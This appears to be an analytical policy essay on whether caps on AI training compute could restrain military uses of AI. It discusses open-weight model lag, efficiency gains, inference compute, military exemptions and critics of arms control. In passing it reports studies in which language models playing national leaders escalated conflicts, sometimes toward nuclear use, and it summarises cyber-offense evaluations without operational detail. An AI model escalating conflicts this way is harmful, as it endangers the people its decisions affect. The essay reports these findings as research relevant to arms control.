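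Large-scale planning seems the most likely task to need a frontier model. The Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to combine information from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace fast enough to help a commander decide. The American armed forces used Claude, a large model, for targeting in Iran. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. But a smaller model might also have worked, and no public test measures how the quality of a campaign plan changes with training compute.

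No one can reliably predict how much computation a new ability will require, either. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3. Small versions could hardly add or multiply, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear because tests give no credit for nearly correct answers. That may make no difference to an army, because a plan that gets fuel almost to the tanks still fails. Either way, negotiators who wanted to stop AI from planning campaigns would not know what compute limit to set in the treaty.

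### A hypothesis about military AI

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, are more hopeful about finding such a number. They hypothesize that computing scale tracks certain risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally. If so, states could limit computing for military systems alone and avoid much of the argument over innovation, privacy and economic competition that limits on civilian AI provoke.

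They offer no data for this. They call for experiments on how computing affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning, and say the case for monitoring depends on the results.

Some of the research they cite suggests otherwise. In simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024), five language models each played national leaders who could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. One was Llama-2-Chat, whose largest version took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the cap. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and better reasoning did not prevent it. So a cap could stop an army from getting a more capable planning model but still leave it with one that could start a war by mistake.

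A limit on military computing alone would also miss most of the relevant computing. Park and colleagues' military model needed only a tiny fraction of the computation that Alibaba had used for the civilian model it was built on. Even if risk rises with computing, it may depend on the civilian developer's computing, which a military limit would not count. The hypothesis is worth testing, but for now it only weakly supports a treaty.

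### How far behind are the models that anyone can download?

Armies can already download capable open-weight models, and the best of these are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the date when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) compares open-weight models with frontier models on general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) make the same comparison for cyber operations.

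| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best in December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days | Raschka |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends partly on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the figure grows daily until a better open model appears. The lag also depends on which ability is measured. NIST found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but on cyber it was similar to one from February.

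It is unclear whether open models' lag on cyber is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6–10 months for most of 2025, so its newer figure of 4–7 months suggested that open models were catching up. But it warned that this might not last, because in April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. Kimi K3's poor result and the October comparison both suggest that open models have not yet matched those jumps.

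These are civilian tests, and AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so the lag in military planning could be longer or shorter. But a training limit could keep an ability from every army only if that ability depended on roughly the last half-year of progress or on future progress.

The computation used to train the open models poses just as much of a problem for a cap. Epoch AI estimates that several leading ones from 2025 and early 2026, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed them all but forbidden GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though it calls that estimate speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated computation, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 150 for GPT-5, a difference within the margin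 of error.

Open models above the cap exist too. Meta trained the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It released the model in July 2024, and anyone who downloaded it then still has a copy.

### How quickly a fixed cap loses its meaning

Kimi K2.5 could do so much with so little because developers keep finding better algorithms and data. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, meaning that developers need that much less computation each year for the same performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a figure of three, at which a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* thinks that it could be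 ten or more. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability. (MIRI is the institute where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty.)

*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that states would have to keep lowering the cap, and that training could eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors. The table shows how soon this could happen for an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP today. Its last column uses 16 H100 chips, which can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year and are the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft leaves unregistered.

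| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until the ability fits under a cap of 10^25 FLOP | Time until 16 chips could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.3 years |

Diplomacy is slow by comparison. The UN talks on autonomous weapons will continue until 2028 without any promise of a treaty. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, a cap agreed today that took two years to enter into force would have to be nine times lower by then to stop the same ability.

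All these calculations assume that efficiency would improve as fast under a cap as it has without one, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the adoption of the transformer, a new model design, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both bring larger gains in larger training runs. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have resulted from developers' computing budgets, which grew about fourfold a year. If a cap stopped that growth, efficiency would probably improve more slowly.

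Distillation may have a similar effect. If developers make their cheaper models partly by training them on the answers of larger ones, a cap that forbids better large models will eventually leave them with no better answers to train on. For both reasons, a cap might last longer than the table suggests, but no state has tried one, so we can only guess how much longer.

### More thinking after training

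A developer can also improve a trained model's results by letting it work for longer on each problem. A cap on training doesn't cover this computation.

Raising a model's token limit can have a large effect on cyber operations. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of the hacking tasks models could manage, in hours of human work. GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. For a model with 100 billion parameters, ten million tokens take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly an hour and a half on one chip at the speed assumed earlier.

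Extra tokens don't always help. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 at first advanced about as fast as Claude Opus 4.6, then got stuck after step 11. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to pursue a long plan.

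This matters because the tasks that benefit from more tokens are largely the ones a training limit might have restricted. A planning staff, for example, can leave a model running overnight on a full rack of chips, compare its plans in the morning, and run it again. A drone identifying a vehicle has little use for extra tokens because it has only a fraction of a second and a small battery.

The cost of running models won't stop them either. At advertised prices, AISI's 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. Better algorithms account for a factor of about three a year, and cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest.

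### Rules that leave out the armed forces

A training limit can't restrict armies if governments exempt them, as they often have. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the user is a private company. If someone later uses such a system for civilian purposes, the Act applies. EU lawmakers justified the exclusion partly by saying that national security remains each member state's responsibility. They also considered international law the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

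The practical effect depends on who trains the model. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public has the usual duties even if an army is also a customer, but an army that trained the same model purely for its own use would have none.

Nuclear safeguards contain a narrower exception. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members from making nuclear explosives but lets them use nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering submarines. Paragraph 14 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement, published in 1972, therefore lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military use. The state must first tell the agency and promise not to make explosives with the material. The state and the agency agree on when the exemption applies, and the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the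 exempt material. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or see classified information about it. Inspections resume once the material returns to peaceful use. Australia and Brazil have opened talks with the agency about such arrangements for submarines.

A training treaty could copy this by letting an army withdraw a declared number of chips. Whether that is harmless depends on the number. At the speed assumed earlier, 500 chips would need about 19 months of continuous work to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a yearly inspection to confirm that nobody had added more chips would be a meaningful check. An exemption for 10,000 chips would allow

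10,000 × (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

in 100 days, more than three times the cap.

Returning chips to inspection is a weaker check than returning submarine fuel. Inspectors can measure the fuel and compare it with what the state took out, but they cannot tell from the chips what the army trained on them, and the army keeps the model.

### A cap below today's best models

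In the first example in this history of negotiations, states might agree to cap training runs at 10^25 FLOP. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the cap would prohibit developers from training another model on the scale of the best existing ones.

Under a training limit, an army that already runs a frontier model on its own servers could still adapt it, connect it to new data and give it more computing time. To prevent this, states would also have to delete existing models or confine them to inspected data centres, and they could not easily prove that no other copies remained.

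A training cap would favour whichever state was ahead when it took effect, because that state's army would keep its models while a rival could no longer legally train equally capable ones. The rival would have reason to refuse the deal, or to use open models and wait for better algorithms to close the gap. The cap might still delay successors to today's models, but it would do little to limit what armies can already do.

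### A cap at the present frontier

Suppose instead that states set the cap at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The argument for indirect control is strongest here, because no army would have to give anything up and the cap would apply to abilities that don't exist yet.

Even here the cap works more like a brake than a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. If efficiency improves by a factor of e each year, progress without a cap is equivalent to 5e times as much computation. With a cap, only the factor e remains. The time needed to make what would have been one year's progress is then

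ln(5e) ÷ ln(e) years

That comes to about 2.5 years if e is 3, 1.7 years if it is 10, and 1.4 years if it is 60. If the cap slowed the search for better algorithms, so that e fell to 1.5, it would take five years. The formula treats better algorithms and more computation as interchangeable, which is only roughly true, and it ignores gains from running a trained model for longer on each problem.

A delay of that kind could matter for cyber operations and planning, but it would not affect target recognition. The cap also would not stop existing frontier capabilities from spreading. Open-weight developers could legally catch up with the frozen frontier, and they might do so within a year if the recent lag of three to seven months holds. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year, so an army might soon not need a data centre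 to run them.

Negotiators would have to decide whether the frontier includes models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the published scores earlier with private models. An army with early access to such a model would start with more capability than the public record shows.

### A cap that exempts armed forces

Exempting militaries from a training limit might at first change very little, because armies mostly buy frontier models from companies or download them. As long as they do, a cap on companies also limits armies, even if the treaty never mentions them.

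Exempting militaries from a training limit would give them a reason to stop buying commercial models. If companies could not train models above 5 × 10^26 FLOP but the defence ministry could, only the ministry would have a way to get a better model. It could hire the companies' engineers, or pay a company to do the training under a military contract. The largest training runs would then take place in secret facilities, where whistleblowers face the heaviest penalties and inspectors have the least access.

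The civilian limit would lose credibility too. A rival could not tell whether chips missing from the civilian account had gone to a permitted military project or to a hidden civilian one. Each state would also have to assume that the other's army was training larger models, since it could do so legally. Of the three caps, this one restrains armies the least, because it applies only to civilian developers.

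### Does arms control suit a general-purpose technology?

Some critics think the choice of cap doesn't matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that arms control works by counting weapons and limiting their number, and that treating AI this way is a category error because the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a fraudulent email without leaving an inspector anything to count. They think the real competition is over chips, factories, electricity and skilled people, and want the United States to deny these to its adversaries without a treaty. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.

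Dodge and Hochberg are right that a model's uses can change, which is a good reason to doubt that inspectors could check use by examining models. This is a much less persuasive argument against limits on training, which would be checked by counting chips and computation. They say chips and computation can't be inspected or capped, but export controls also require governments to find out where chips go and who uses them. Their own examples show how difficult that is, including the case of three men charged in Singapore with lying about where servers containing restricted chips were going.

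They also expect China to sign a treaty and cheat while American courts enforce it at home. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, as evidence that detection is useless without a willingness to act. But a training run above a cap set at the present frontier would be hard to hide. To exceed 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a state would need about 145,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, and Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000. Spreading the work over many sites or a longer period would make it harder to detect. A cap of 10^25 FLOP is much easier to break in secret, since 2,900 chips could exceed it in the same 100 days.

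Lamberth and Scharre also compare AI to electricity, but reach a different conclusion. They liken a treaty against all military AI to a nineteenth-century treaty against industrialisation. States of that era did, however, agree to limit particular products of industry, such as poison gas and submarines, with mixed results. Lamberth and Scharre find restrictions on large-scale computing attractive because they can work even if some chips are smuggled in, since a few hundred chips aren't enough to train a frontier model. They concede that computing becomes a far weaker point of control once a trained model is public.

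Fujimoto and Benz, who support arms control, compare military AI to biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a formal verification system. They attribute this to the number of companies and governments involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and most biological research also having peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

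Supporters of training limits can accept most of this and reply that slowing new capabilities is worthwhile even if nobody controls their use. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that careful development at the frontier can give others time to understand new abilities and build defences before those abilities spread. AISI similarly describes the lag of open models as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed systems.

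The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. In cyber operations, they can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before an enemy has a model good enough to find them. They still have to act quickly, because attackers can use a published repair to work out where the flaw is, as the Firefox experiment showed. An extra year before AI can run a whole campaign would give governments time to test such systems in exercises, train officers to question them, and negotiate rules on who must approve an attack. An extra year would do almost nothing for a soldier hiding from a drone, because the model that recognises people from the air already fits on the drone.
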